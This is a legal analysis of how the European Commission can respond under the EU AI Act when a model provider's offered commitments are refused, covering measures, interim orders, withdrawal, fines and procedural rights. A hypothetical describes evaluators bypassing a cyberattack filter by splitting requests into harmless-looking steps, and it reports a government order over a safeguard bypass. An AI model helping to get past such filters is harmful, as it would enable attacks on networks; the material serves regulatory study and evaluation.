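Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. The EU courts have long held that the reasons must be clear enough for the company to understand the decision and for a court to review it, but do not have to answer every argument.

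Both duties apply only if there is a legal act or a decision. If the Commission adopts a formal decision rejecting the offer, it has to give reasons. An official's remark that an offer is too weak probably doesn't trigger either duty. A letter may or may not trigger them, depending on its content and legal effect. The same factors affect whether the provider can challenge the letter in court.

The AI Act also has a more specific rule, *Article 94* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). It gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), with any necessary changes. Article 18 requires the authorities that check products on the EU market to state the "exact grounds" for any "measure, decision or order" they take. They must also tell the company about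 it without delay, along with the available legal remedies.

Before acting, the authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to comment. It can skip this step if the matter is urgent, for example for health or safety reasons, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what it did.

It is debatable whether refusing commitments is a "measure, decision or order". A provider could argue that "measure" is broad, and that a refusal takes away its chance to end the matter on the terms it proposed. The Commission could reply that the rule is about action against a company or its product, such as an order to take something off the market, and that a refusal does not change the provider's position. The Commission's reading seems more natural the more informal the refusal is, but no public case has tested it.

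A request for measures under Article 93(1) fits the wording much better. A provider whose offer has failed should therefore have time to comment, normally 10 working days, before the Commission makes such a request at the latest, and should receive the exact grounds with the request itself. The Commission would have to show why its measures are necessary, which is hard to do without explaining why the provider's offer was not enough.

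The right to good administration in Article 41 of the Charter also requires the Commission to handle a person's affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time, and to hear them before taking an individual measure that would harm them. The Commission could not properly ignore an offer indefinitely, or refuse one to punish a provider for criticising it. But Article 41 does not entitle a provider to a negotiated outcome.

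If the Commission refuses an offer informally and then takes no further action, the provider may not learn why. The Commission would not have issued a request for measures, which would state its grounds, or a final decision of the kind the DSA requires. The provider could cite its right to good administration and ask for a written explanation, but it could not be sure of getting one.

### An example of an inadequate offer

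Suppose that the AI Office evaluates a model and finds that it can give people with little expertise real help in attacking computer networks. The provider has a filter to block such requests, but the evaluators get past it in 40 of 200 attempts, mostly by splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps. During a structured dialogue under Article 93(2), the provider offers to:

- install a stricter filter within two months
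- verify the identity of customers who want to use the model for security work
- suspend accounts that repeatedly ask for help with attacks
- send the AI Office a report on its own tests every six months.

It does not offer to let anyone outside the company test the new filter.

The Commission could accept this offer, since it consists of mitigation measures and a way of reporting on them. It would also have good grounds to refuse. The new filter does not exist yet, and the provider presumably thought the old one worked too. "Stricter" is not a measurable standard, so the Commission might be unable to prove later that the provider had broken its commitment. The offer also includes no measures for the two months before the new filter is ready. If other companies sell access to the model through their own cloud services, the filter might not cover their customers.

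Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do it. The provider could object on that ground, but the objection is weak if *Alrosa* applies, because commitments can then go further than what the Commission could impose. A better objection is that the AI Office can test the filter itself under Article 92. However, the Office would have to consult the Board before an evaluation and find staff or experts to carry it out, so regular outside tests at the provider's expense would probably be easier.

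The provider might also point to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*, which describes commitments that include an internal monitoring framework run by a dedicated team. The Commission could answer that the situations differ because anyone can see whether an online shop displays the information it promised, but finding a way around a filter takes skilled and persistent testing.

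If the Commission has to state exact grounds, calling the commitments "insufficient" should not be enough. To show the provider what to change, it could write that its evaluators had bypassed the existing filter in a fifth of their attempts, that the offer set no standard for the new filter, and that nobody independent of the provider would check it.

The Commission could also try to narrow the offer. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* describes a case in which the Commission accepted commitments on some concerns and continued to pursue another. Here it might accept the identity checks and account suspensions but leave the filter for a later order. But a decision under Article 93(3) covers the commitments as offered and closes the matter, so it would be safer for the provider to submit the checks and suspensions as a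 separate offer, and for the Commission to limit its declaration to the concerns they resolve.

Sending the whole offer back would probably be more useful. The AI Office could explain what is missing and invite the provider to try again, although neither Article 93 nor *Alrosa* obliges it to. In a revised offer, the provider could promise that:

- an independent tester, chosen with the AI Office's agreement, will try to bypass the filter before its launch and every six months afterwards
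- no more than 2 of 200 attempts will succeed, using a test method agreed in advance
- the AI Office will receive the full results
- the provider will fix any failure within 14 days, and will block unverified customers from security-related tasks until it has done so
- the same safeguards will apply wherever customers can use the model.

An outside tester could try to bypass the filter through an API, as a customer would, without the model's weights or source code. The provider would then have less reason to worry that the tester could leak its secrets.

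The Commission could still refuse the revised offer. It might consider even two successes in 200 too many if a single successful attack could shut down a hospital or a power grid. But it would now have a specific disagreement to explain and would find it harder to show that withdrawing the model was necessary.

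## What can the Commission order after refusing an offer?

After refusing an offer, the Commission can order the provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It doesn't have to order anything, though. It can also continue the dialogue, ask for more information, evaluate the model again, impose interim measures, open formal proceedings or take no further step.

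### No fixed order

The Act does not prescribe a sequence for using the powers to request information, evaluate models and request measures, although Lawfare describes them as "designed to escalate in sequence" and the AI Office may well use them that way. The structured dialogue is also optional, so the Commission could request measures without having discussed commitments. The main constraint is that some powers have conditions, such as the evaluation the Commission needs before it can order mitigation measures.

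The simplest option is to continue the dialogue, but under the European Commission's text of Article 93, this must happen before the Commission requests a measure. After that, the provider apparently can't offer commitments in place of the measure, although the AI Office could open a new dialogue before requesting a different one. A provider that still wants a commitment decision therefore has reason to improve its offer quickly.

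If the Commission doubts that a promised safeguard would work, it can request the provider's test results under Article 91. For anything beyond the standard documentation, it would have to link its request to a legal duty, most obviously the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

A new evaluation makes sense if the model has changed since the last one. A provider doesn't need approval to introduce the measures it offered, and it can then argue that the earlier findings no longer apply to its model. The AI Office would have to consult the Board again before testing the new version.

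The Commission can also open formal proceedings, which can end in a fine. No rule prevents it from requesting measures before or during the proceedings.

Finally, the Commission could take no further action. The provider would then have no order to comply with, but it would also lack the declaration of "no further grounds for action" that a commitment decision contains. The Commission could return to the same concern later.

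### Orders to comply with the Act

The three points of Article 93(1) apply only "where necessary and appropriate". Point (a) lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of model providers. For example, it could request that a provider publish an overdue summary of training content, but this would rarely resolve the concern that led the provider to offer commitments.

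Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Lawfare describes point (a) as a power to make a provider "comply with its obligations", which is broader than the wording.

The legislators may have left Article 55 out deliberately. If the Commission could order a provider to comply with the duty to mitigate systemic risks, it could skip the evaluation that point (b) requires for mitigation measures. This explanation works less well for the duties to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft, so the omission could also be an oversight. The July 2026 amendments did not add Article 55. A court would probably be reluctant to add it to a power that the Commission can enforce with fines.

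Article 93 doesn't expressly let the Commission order a provider to comply with Article 55, but the Commission's other powers narrow that gap in practice. If a provider fails to report an incident, the Commission can request information about it under Article 91. If the provider tests its model badly, the AI Office can test the model itself. If the provider protects the model's weights poorly, the Commission could order mitigation measures, provided an evaluation finds a serious enough risk. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without ordering anything first, because Article 101 covers any infringement of the Act's "relevant provisions".

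### Orders to reduce a systemic risk

Point (b) is the closest match for a refused offer, since it also concerns mitigation measures for a systemic risk at EU level. It requires an evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but the AI Office need not have started the evaluation to look into a systemic risk. If it came across the risk while checking compliance, that evaluation should be enough.

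The Commission can issue an order without finding that the provider broke the law. For instance, a provider that meets all its duties could still receive an order if researchers discover a new way around its safeguards.

The Commission can also order measures the provider did not offer. In the earlier example, evaluators got past a model's filter against cyberattacks in 40 of 200 attempts. The Commission could order the identity checks and account suspensions that the provider had proposed, and add a standard for the new filter. It could set a target, such as a maximum number of successful attempts, or prescribe a particular method. A target is often easier to defend, because the provider usually knows more than the Commission about how to change its model. But the Commission then needs a reliable test of whether the provider has met the target.

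In some respects, the Commission may get less from an order than from a deal. As *Alrosa* established for competition law, a company can offer more than the Commission could impose. For example, a provider might agree to pay for outside testing every six months for as long as the model is on sale. To order this testing, the Commission would have to show that it was necessary and that the Commission's own evaluations would not be enough. The Commission therefore has a reason not to refuse a good offer too readily.

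### Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Under point (c), the Commission may request that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is the most drastic of the powers, and it has the fewest written conditions. Point (c) does not mention an evaluation, an infringement or systemic risk, so the only test is whether the measure is necessary and appropriate.

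A literal reading of this would allow the Commission to take a whole model off the market without the evaluation it would need to order a better filter. It would be strange if the harsher measure were easier to justify, and a provider would certainly say so. The provider could also cite the EU's general rules on product safety. Article 19 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 (EUR-Lex, 2024) provides for the withdrawal or recall of a product with a serious risk where "no other effective means" can eliminate the risk. The authority must base its decision that the risk is serious on an appropriate risk assessment. The AI Act does not apply Article 19 to models, but a court could use it as a guide to what "necessary" means.

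The Commission could answer that the legislators put the evaluation requirement in point (b), not point (c), and that an emergency may leave no time for an evaluation. The wording seems to support this. But the principle of proportionality still applies, so the Commission would need strong evidence, such as an incident, the provider's own tests or an alert from the scientific panel.

"Restrict" can include measures well short of a ban. The Commission could ask a provider to stop accepting new customers or to limit the model to verified users. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in June 2026. It limited Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public received Claude Fable 5, the same model with classifiers (automatic filters) that sent requests about cybersecurity,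 biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

An order like that would be hard to classify. Limiting access to verified users restricts the model's availability, as in point (c), but it also mitigates a risk, as in point (b), and only point (b) requires an evaluation. A provider could object that the Commission was using point (c) to avoid the evaluation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives this objection some support. Its preamble bars the AI Office from getting around the limits of one specific power by relying on a related general one. That passage concerns AI systems, but the reasoning would fit models too.

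### Is a request binding?

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, so it is hard to regard the request as optional. Lawfare also describes Article 93 as a power to "require" action.

However, Article 93(3) requires a "decision" to make commitments binding, while Article 93(1) does not mention one. The July 2026 amendments also distinguish between two ways of asking for information about AI systems. A company must answer a request made by decision but does not have to answer a "simple request". A provider could therefore argue that a request for measures made without a formal decision is closer to a simple request.

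The argument is probably too weak to rely on. The Act expressly provides a fine for ignoring a request for measures about a model, but none for declining a simple request about an AI system. The Commission can also avoid the problem by adopting a formal decision. It already does this for access to models, where Article 92 of the Act refers only to a "request" but Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation provides for a decision.

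The Act lists what a request for information or model access must contain, but has no such list for a request for measures. Article 94 supplies some of the missing rules. The Commission has to state its exact grounds, and the provider can ask for more time in the same way as for an information request.

Even a binding request depends on the provider to carry it out, because Article 93 does not give the Commission power to switch a model off or change its code. If the provider refuses, the Commission's main response is a fine. Uuk pointed out that the Act mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply, but does not set out the grounds or procedure for imposing them on model providers. The final Implementing Regulation did not add either.

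### The right to be heard

Article 94 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) normally gives the provider at least 10 working days to comment before the Commission requests a measure. Suppose the Commission sends its planned measure on Friday 8 January 2027. If the period starts on the next working day, as Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation provides for time limits under the Act, the provider has until at least Friday 22 January to comment.

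The period for comments must be "appropriate" and last at least ten working days. Two weeks may be enough to comment on an order to publish a missing document, but it is very little time for an order to rebuild a safeguard, because the provider may need to test whether the measure would work.

The provider can use this time to argue that the Commission has misunderstood the risk, that the measure isn't feasible or that a milder one would be enough. It can also submit a better offer. Strictly speaking, the Commission can accept the offer as binding commitments only if the structured dialogue is still open, so the provider should ask the AI Office to continue or reopen it.

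The Commission might be able to treat the dialogue itself as the hearing if the AI Office had told the provider which measure it was planning and why, and had given it at least 10 working days to reply. A general discussion of the provider's own proposals would not be enough, because a provider can't comment properly on a measure it hasn't seen.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order a measure first and hear the provider afterwards, but refusing an offer does not in itself make a case urgent. If the AI Office has spent four months discussing a risk with the provider, it would need to explain why it could not wait two more weeks for the hearing, for example because criminals had just started to exploit the underlying weakness.

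Article 94 protects only the provider of the model. A company that has built its product on the model could lose its business if the Commission has the model withdrawn, but it has no right to be heard under that article. It may not even learn of the plan, because the Act does not require the Commission to publish a request for measures or announce it in advance. By contrast, the AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance for AI systems.

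### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation provides a separate way to act quickly. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). The Commission can order interim measures by decision if:

- it has not yet opened formal proceedings
- the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers
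- there is a prima facie infringement of the Act, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

The measures can include preventing a model from being made available on the market. The Commission can order them without an evaluation if the provider appears to have breached Article 55. A systemic risk alone is not enough, so the Commission cannot use Article 5(3) when a dangerous weakness appears in a model whose provider seems to have done everything the Act requires.

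Uuk supported the power because failures in a widely used model can spread rapidly to the products built on it. But he called restricting it to the period before formal proceedings "arbitrary", since investigations of complex models take time and a serious risk may emerge late. The Commission kept the restriction, set no maximum duration for interim measures, and did not explain what happens to them when formal proceedings begin.

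Uuk also wanted the regulation to confirm that interim measures can apply to models already on the market. The final text does not say this expressly, but Article 5(3) of the regulation uses the term "making available", which Article 3 of the Act defines as any commercial supply for distribution or use. "Placing on the market" is narrower and covers only the first time a model is made available. Article 5(3) should therefore also cover a model that customers already use.

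The legal basis is more doubtful. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) asked the Commission to delete the provision, arguing that an implementing regulation cannot create powers the Act does not contain and that EU law allows such measures only for AI systems. The second claim is too broad, because Article 93(1)(c) of the Act expressly allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act does not mention interim measures against model providers.

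The Commission based the Implementing Regulation on two provisions of the Act. Article 92(6) allows it to regulate how evaluations work, and Article 101(6) allows it to lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that can lead to a fine. An order to take a model off the market is not part of an evaluation. It is also hard to call it an arrangement for formal proceedings when the Commission can adopt it only before those proceedings open. In competition law, Regulation 1/2003 itself gives the Commission the power to order interim measures and requires it to limit how long they last.

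The best defence is perhaps that Article 5(3) creates no new power and only describes how the Commission can use Article 93 in an emergency. Article 94 already allows urgent measures without a prior hearing. On this view, however, Article 93(1) would have to permit the interim measure, and the Commission would have to show that the measure was necessary and appropriate.

CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard, and asked for a requirement that the risk be "direct and immediate". The final version contains neither. But Article 94 of the Act should apply to interim measures as it does to any other measure, so the Commission would still have to hear the provider first, or as soon as possible afterwards if the matter was too urgent to wait.

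A recent competition case involved a much longer process. According to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU*, the Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's policy of blocking rival AI providers from WhatsApp. It sent Meta statements of objections in February and April 2026, and only then ordered interim measures. An urgent case about a dangerous model would presumably have to move faster.

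The sanctions for disobeying the Meta order are also clearer. According to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*, the Commission may impose fines or daily penalty payments if Meta does not comply. Article 101 of the AI Act, by contrast, does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine. The Commission could argue that the measure was also a request under Article 93, or fine the provider for the original infringement, but either route would be less straightforward than applying an express rule.

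The Commission might therefore do better to rely on Article 93(1)(c), even in an emergency. That power is in the Act itself and does not require an apparent infringement. The Commission can still use it after formal proceedings open, and can fine a provider that does not comply. Article 5(3) would be more useful where the Commission wants a clearly temporary measure and already has good evidence of an infringement.

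### Taking a hosted model off the market

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available, and recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that organisations are already using. The definitions still do not cover models in the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 3, which includes the July 2026 amendments, so the Commission would have to apply them to models by analogy.

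The difference hardly matters for a model that runs only on the provider's servers, because the provider can close access to new customers and disable it for existing ones with much the same technical steps. If cloud companies also offer the model, the provider will need their cooperation.

A government order can quickly take an AI model off the market, as happened in the United States in June 2026. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after Fable's public release. The government cited a demonstrated way of bypassing the safeguards, which Anthropic considered narrow and already known. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to act, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

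An order under the AI Act would apply to the EU market, and a provider can identify most EU customers from their billing details or internet connection. The order would therefore be less likely to affect users worldwide, although some EU users would get around a regional block. The provider could also keep using the model internally and selling it outside the EU.

Anthropic restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available globally again on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass. Article 93 has no rules on such a return. It does not require the Commission to state what the provider must do to get the model back on the market, or to review a withdrawal after a certain time. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found this weakness to be common. Only seven contained binding stopping requirements, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop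 or when operation may resume. When exercising its right to be heard, a provider should ask for clear conditions for lifting the measure.

Switching off a hosted model can also do harm. A hospital or bank may have built the model into software it uses every day, and replacing the model takes time. If the risk allows, the Commission could reduce the damage by stopping new sales at once and giving existing customers 60 days to move.

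Withdrawing a model may not stop everything it was doing. Perez warns that for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, a stop at one point "may leave the activity running elsewhere". For example, a customer's agent might switch automatically to another company's model or leave programs running.

### When the weights are public

Anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can run the model without the provider's help. The provider can still partly comply with an order to withdraw the model by deleting the files from its own website, asking other sites to remove them and ceasing to offer the model as a service. This would make the model harder to find and might discourage businesses from adopting it.

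A recall would achieve much less, since the provider usually doesn't know who has copies and cannot disable them. The provider could publish a safer version, but users could keep the old one, and those who want to misuse the model have the most reason to keep it. The Commission can address requests under Article 93 only to providers, so it could not use that article to order every user to delete the model. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be "technically unworkable", especially for open-source models.

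The legislators recognised a similar problem in July 2026 when they banned certain AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, providers should only have to take reasonable measures to correct misuse, and what is reasonable depends in part on how they released the system, including whether they released it as open source. A court might well take the same view of a model. It could uphold an order to stop distributing the weights but reject an order to retrieve every copy.

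Acting before publication would be far more effective. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The law is less clear, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission could argue that a finished model awaiting release is no longer in development, and that its power to prevent a model from being made available would otherwise have little use. Its case would be easier to make if the provider already sold the model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later.

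### Action against products built on the model

The Commission may also be able to act against a provider's own products, such as a chatbot that runs on the provider's model. Under the new Articles 75 to 75d, the AI Office can order the company to bring the chatbot into compliance, add warnings for users, meet conditions before offering it, or withdraw, recall or disable it. The Office must notify the relevant national authority before it restricts or withdraws a system in that country.

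The AI Office would need evidence that the chatbot itself breaks the Act. A systemic risk from the underlying model would not be enough, so this route cannot replace Article 93. But if the chatbot does break the rules, the AI Office has a wider choice of measures and can impose periodic penalty payments until the company complies.

National authorities oversee most products made by other companies. After a provider stopped distributing its model, these authorities could still act against unlawful products built on downloaded copies, but they would have to find and deal with each product individually.

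### The options compared

The table covers the Commission's options against the model's provider. For any request for measures, it must also respect the right to be heard.

| Option | Main conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the dialogue | The Commission has not yet requested the measure in question | The provider can improve its offer |
| Request more information | Beyond the standard documentation, the information must be necessary to assess compliance | The provider must answer |
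| Evaluate the model, or evaluate it again | The AI Office consults the Board; for a compliance check, the information already gathered is insufficient | May provide the evidence for ordering mitigation measures |
| Request compliance, Article 93(1)(a) | Necessary and appropriate; covers only Articles 53 and 54 | The provider must correct the breach |
| Request mitigation measures, Article 93(1)(b) | Necessary and appropriate; an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern | The provider must reduce the risk, but the model can stay on the market |
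| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93(1)(c) | Necessary and appropriate | Limits or ends supply in the EU, but cannot retrieve published weights |
| Order interim measures | Before formal proceedings; urgent risk of serious damage; prima facie infringement | Can block the model quickly, but the legal basis is open to challenge |
| Open formal proceedings | Conduct for which Article 101 allows a fine | May end in a fine |
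| Take no further step | None | No new duties for the provider, but no formal end to the matter |

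## What steps lead from a refused offer to a fine?

The Commission can fine a provider only for conduct that the AI Act makes punishable, which does not include making an inadequate offer. Before imposing a fine, it must open formal proceedings, send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. As of 6 December 2026, it had apparently not opened proceedings against anyone. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). According to Bloomberg's sources, proceedings could open in December or January.

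### Conduct that can lead to a fine

Under Article 101(1), in the European Commission's text of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
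- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Suppose again that evaluators got past a provider's filter against cyberattacks in 40 of 200 attempts, and that the Commission refused the provider's offer to install a stricter one. The Commission could open proceedings at once, alleging that the provider had negligently failed to mitigate a systemic risk. But Article 55 sets no maximum failure rate for filters, so the Commission would have to show that this rate breached the duty to mitigate.

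The Commission could instead order the provider to reduce the number of successful attempts to 2, and open proceedings only if the provider did not do so. This would take longer, but the infringement would be easier to prove. It is also the only option if the provider has met all its duties and the model is dangerous anyway, because the Commission could then fine the provider only for disobeying an order.

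The Commission could use the refused offer as evidence. A provider that offers to fix a weakness will usually describe it, and neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation stops the Commission from using that description to show that the provider knew about the problem. A provider would be wise to explain what its new measures would add without conceding that the existing ones were unlawful.

### Opening the proceedings

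Article 5(1) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to open proceedings over any of the conduct listed in Article 101. It sets no deadline and no minimum level of evidence. The Commission needs a decision to close or reopen proceedings, but Article 5(1) doesn't mention one for opening them. It also doesn't require the Commission to inform the provider or the public, though the Commission would presumably do both.

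The Commission can use its other powers over model providers before it opens proceedings (Article 5(2)), including its powers to investigate and request measures (recital 2). By the time it opens proceedings, it may therefore have evaluated the model, refused an offer and ordered a measure.

The Commission probably keeps these powers once proceedings begin. A provider might argue otherwise, since Article 5(2) only mentions using them before then, but the Act grants them without any such limit, and an implementing regulation could hardly take them away. The main exception is the power to order interim measures, which the regulation restricts to the period before proceedings.

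The provider gains few new rights when the Commission opens proceedings. It has no right to see the Commission's file or respond to the case until it receives the preliminary findings.

### The preliminary findings and the written reply

Article 101(2) of the Act requires the Commission to communicate its preliminary findings and give the provider an opportunity to be heard. Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation lists what the findings must contain. To be useful, they would have to set out the conduct, the evidence and the provisions that the provider allegedly infringed.

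In competition cases, Regulation 1/2003 requires the Commission to base its decision only on objections the company has been able to comment on. The AI rules contain no such provision, but the right to be heard in the Charter of Fundamental Rights should have much the same effect. If the Commission wanted to add a new accusation after the provider's reply, it would probably have to send further findings.

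The Commission doesn't have to discuss the refused offer in its findings. But if the case is about ignoring an order, the provider will probably argue that the order was unnecessary because the offer would have dealt with the risk. The Commission would have good reason to answer that argument in advance.

The provider has at least 21 calendar days to reply to the Commission's findings. If the Commission notified them on Monday 1 March 2027 and set the minimum period, the deadline would be Monday 22 March. The provider can ask for an extension, as it can with a request for information. The Commission can ignore anything it receives late. Digital documents count as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement, so a provider that submits its reply on the last evening risks missing the deadline.

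The reply must not exceed 50 pages. The Annex to the regulation sets the font size and margins and allows at most 4,700 characters per page, so the limit is 235,000 characters, or very roughly 35,000 to 40,000 English words. Annexes to the reply do not count towards the limit if they serve only as evidence and the provider keeps their number and size reasonable. A table of test results would qualify, but an expert report that also argues about what the results mean might not.

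The reply must be in an official EU language. Supporting documents can stay in their original language if that is also an official EU language. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. A false statement could lead to a further fine, although it is unclear whether the second ground in Article 101(1) covers all misleading information or only answers to formal requests. The regulation provides only for a written reply, whereas a company in a competition case can ask for an oral hearing.

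CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's note on the March draft, described these as "tightly structured defence rights" and advised providers to prepare early. The draft set a minimum time limit of 14 days, which CCIA Europe called disproportionately tight for such complex technology. It asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months for complex cases, which it said would match competition law. It also wanted the Commission to be able to waive the page limit if a provider gave good reasons.

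The Commission added a week but did not provide for a waiver. In recital 3, it says it requires short written replies within a set period to reconcile efficient and effective proceedings with the right to be heard. It does not explain why it chose 21 days.

Giving a provider 21 days to respond to the findings may be enough in a simple case, such as an unanswered request for information, but it is harder to justify in a dispute about how dangerous a model is. The provider may already know the issues from the structured dialogue, but it can only ask to see the evidence after it receives the findings. If the 21 days start then, it could spend much of that time arranging access to the file. The Commission could avoid this by starting the period on the day it grants access.

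### Access to the Commission's file

Article 8 gives the provider and its outside advisers different levels of access.

| Who asks for access | What they can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | All documents mentioned in the preliminary findings | The Commission can redact business secrets and other confidential information |
| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider | In principle, every document on the file without redactions | They must follow the Commission's terms of disclosure and cannot show the documents to the provider |

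Neither group has a right to see internal documents or correspondence of the Commission, the Board, the scientific panel or national authorities. The Commission can still disclose and use such material when necessary to prove an infringement.

The outside advisers cannot be employees of the provider when the Commission sets the terms. The regulation doesn't ban them from later joining the provider or one of its competitors. But if they do so during the investigation or in the three years after it, they must promptly tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the confidential documents. The Commission can show them the file electronically or require them to read it at its premises.

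This arrangement protects other companies whose documents are on the file, such as a business customer that complained about the model. It can also make the provider's defence harder, because an outside expert might find a test result that only the provider's engineers could explain, but be unable to show it to them. The advisers have one week after receiving access to ask for a version that the provider can see, or for more advisers to have access. The Commission can agree only in exceptional cases, where this is "indispensable" to the right to be heard.

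Even the advisers are not guaranteed access to the full, unredacted file. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if disclosing it would harm the company that supplied it more than the full document would help the defence. It can also provide redacted documents to avoid a disproportionate delay or administrative burden. In recital 4, the Commission explains that a provider should "always" receive non-confidential versions of the documents mentioned in the findings, but that it should decide case by case how to grant further access.

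A provider may not find out why the Commission refused its offer. The AI Office's assessment of the offer and any comments from the scientific panel are internal documents. The provider is more likely to see an outside evaluator's test report, because the Commission will probably have to mention the report in its findings to rely on it.

The provider may also struggle to check the tests against its own records, since the Commission can require it to disable logging during an evaluation. The Actuarial Association of Europe warned in its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) that without logs the Commission, too, might find it harder to document its evaluation, and therefore to justify later measures against a provider. If a provider disputed that evaluators had bypassed its filter 40 times, the outcome could depend on how carefully the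 evaluators had kept records.

### Business secrets

Under Article 9, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to identify the secrets in documents it has supplied. The company may have to justify each claim, provide a version without the secrets and briefly describe what it has removed. If it fails to, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

The Commission can also reject a confidentiality claim, or decide that there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must then tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must adopt a reasoned decision before it can disclose the information, and wait at least a week after notifying the company of that decision.

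These rules apply to documents that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings", which may not include papers a provider submitted months earlier to support an offer of commitments. The general confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act should protect such papers anyway, but it would be safer for the provider to mark its secrets when it makes the offer.

CCIA Europe considered one week far too short for a company disputing many disclosures at once and asked for extensions, but the final text still allows one week. The general rule on extensions probably doesn't apply, because it covers time limits that the Commission sets, and the regulation itself sets this one.

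The association also objected to how much access outsiders would have, which it said put source code and trade secrets at risk. It wanted to limit access to those who needed to know, and was uneasy about the Commission deciding what to redact. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft already combined redacted documents for the provider with broader access under terms of disclosure. The Commission kept that approach.

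The objection is more persuasive for rivals and business customers whose documents are on the file than for the provider under investigation, since the people reading the provider's secrets are its own advisers. But stricter limits would make it harder for the provider to defend itself, so they would be difficult to combine with the stronger rights of defence that CCIA Europe also wanted.

### Closing and reopening a case

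If the Commission concludes that it has no grounds for a fine, for example because the provider has answered the accusations convincingly, it must close the proceedings by decision. The regulation sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion.

If the case began with a complaint from a downstream provider, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing the case. CCIA Europe thought the Commission should be free to decide whether to do so. Uuk supported the rule because downstream providers bear much of the burden of unsafe models. The Commission kept the rule but did not adopt Uuk's proposal for a formal way for civil society groups, independent researchers and other affected companies to submit evidence.

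A closed case can come back. Article 6(2) allows the Commission to reopen proceedings by decision, including when:

- measures it requested are ineffective
- the provider does not respect binding commitments
- the decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the systemic risks of the model at EU level change significantly.

The word "including" means the Commission can also reopen a case for other reasons. It can reopen a case even if the provider is not at fault. For example, someone else could have supplied the misleading information, or the risk could have grown because criminals found a new way to use an unchanged model.

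PPC Land reported that the draft allowed the Commission to reopen a case "at any time". CCIA Europe said this would create "a permanent state of legal uncertainty" and wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence. The Actuarial Association of Europe pointed out that a change in systemic risk may be unrelated to the provider's conduct, and suggested a time limit or a test focused more on that conduct.

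The Commission removed the words "at any time" but did not add a time limit, so the change makes little practical difference. The recitals give no specific reason for the power to reopen cases. The best argument for it is probably that a model's risks are hard to predict, and that the Commission would be slower to close cases it could never reopen.

Reopening is also less threatening than the critics suggest, because the conditions for a fine still apply. A provider that carried out every measure the Commission ordered has not disobeyed it, even if the measures did not work. The Commission would still have to prove one of the grounds in Article 101(1), as well as intent or negligence, within the limitation period. It might achieve more by requesting better measures.

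### The reference to Article 93(3)

Article 6(2) refers to measures "requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", but in the European Commission's text of the Act, the Commission requests measures under Article 93(1). Article 93(3) is about commitments, which a provider offers.

The simplest explanation is that the Commission meant Article 93(1), because "requested" matches that paragraph's wording and Article 6(2) mentions commitments under Article 93(3) separately. If so, the Commission can reopen a case when its own order has not solved the problem.

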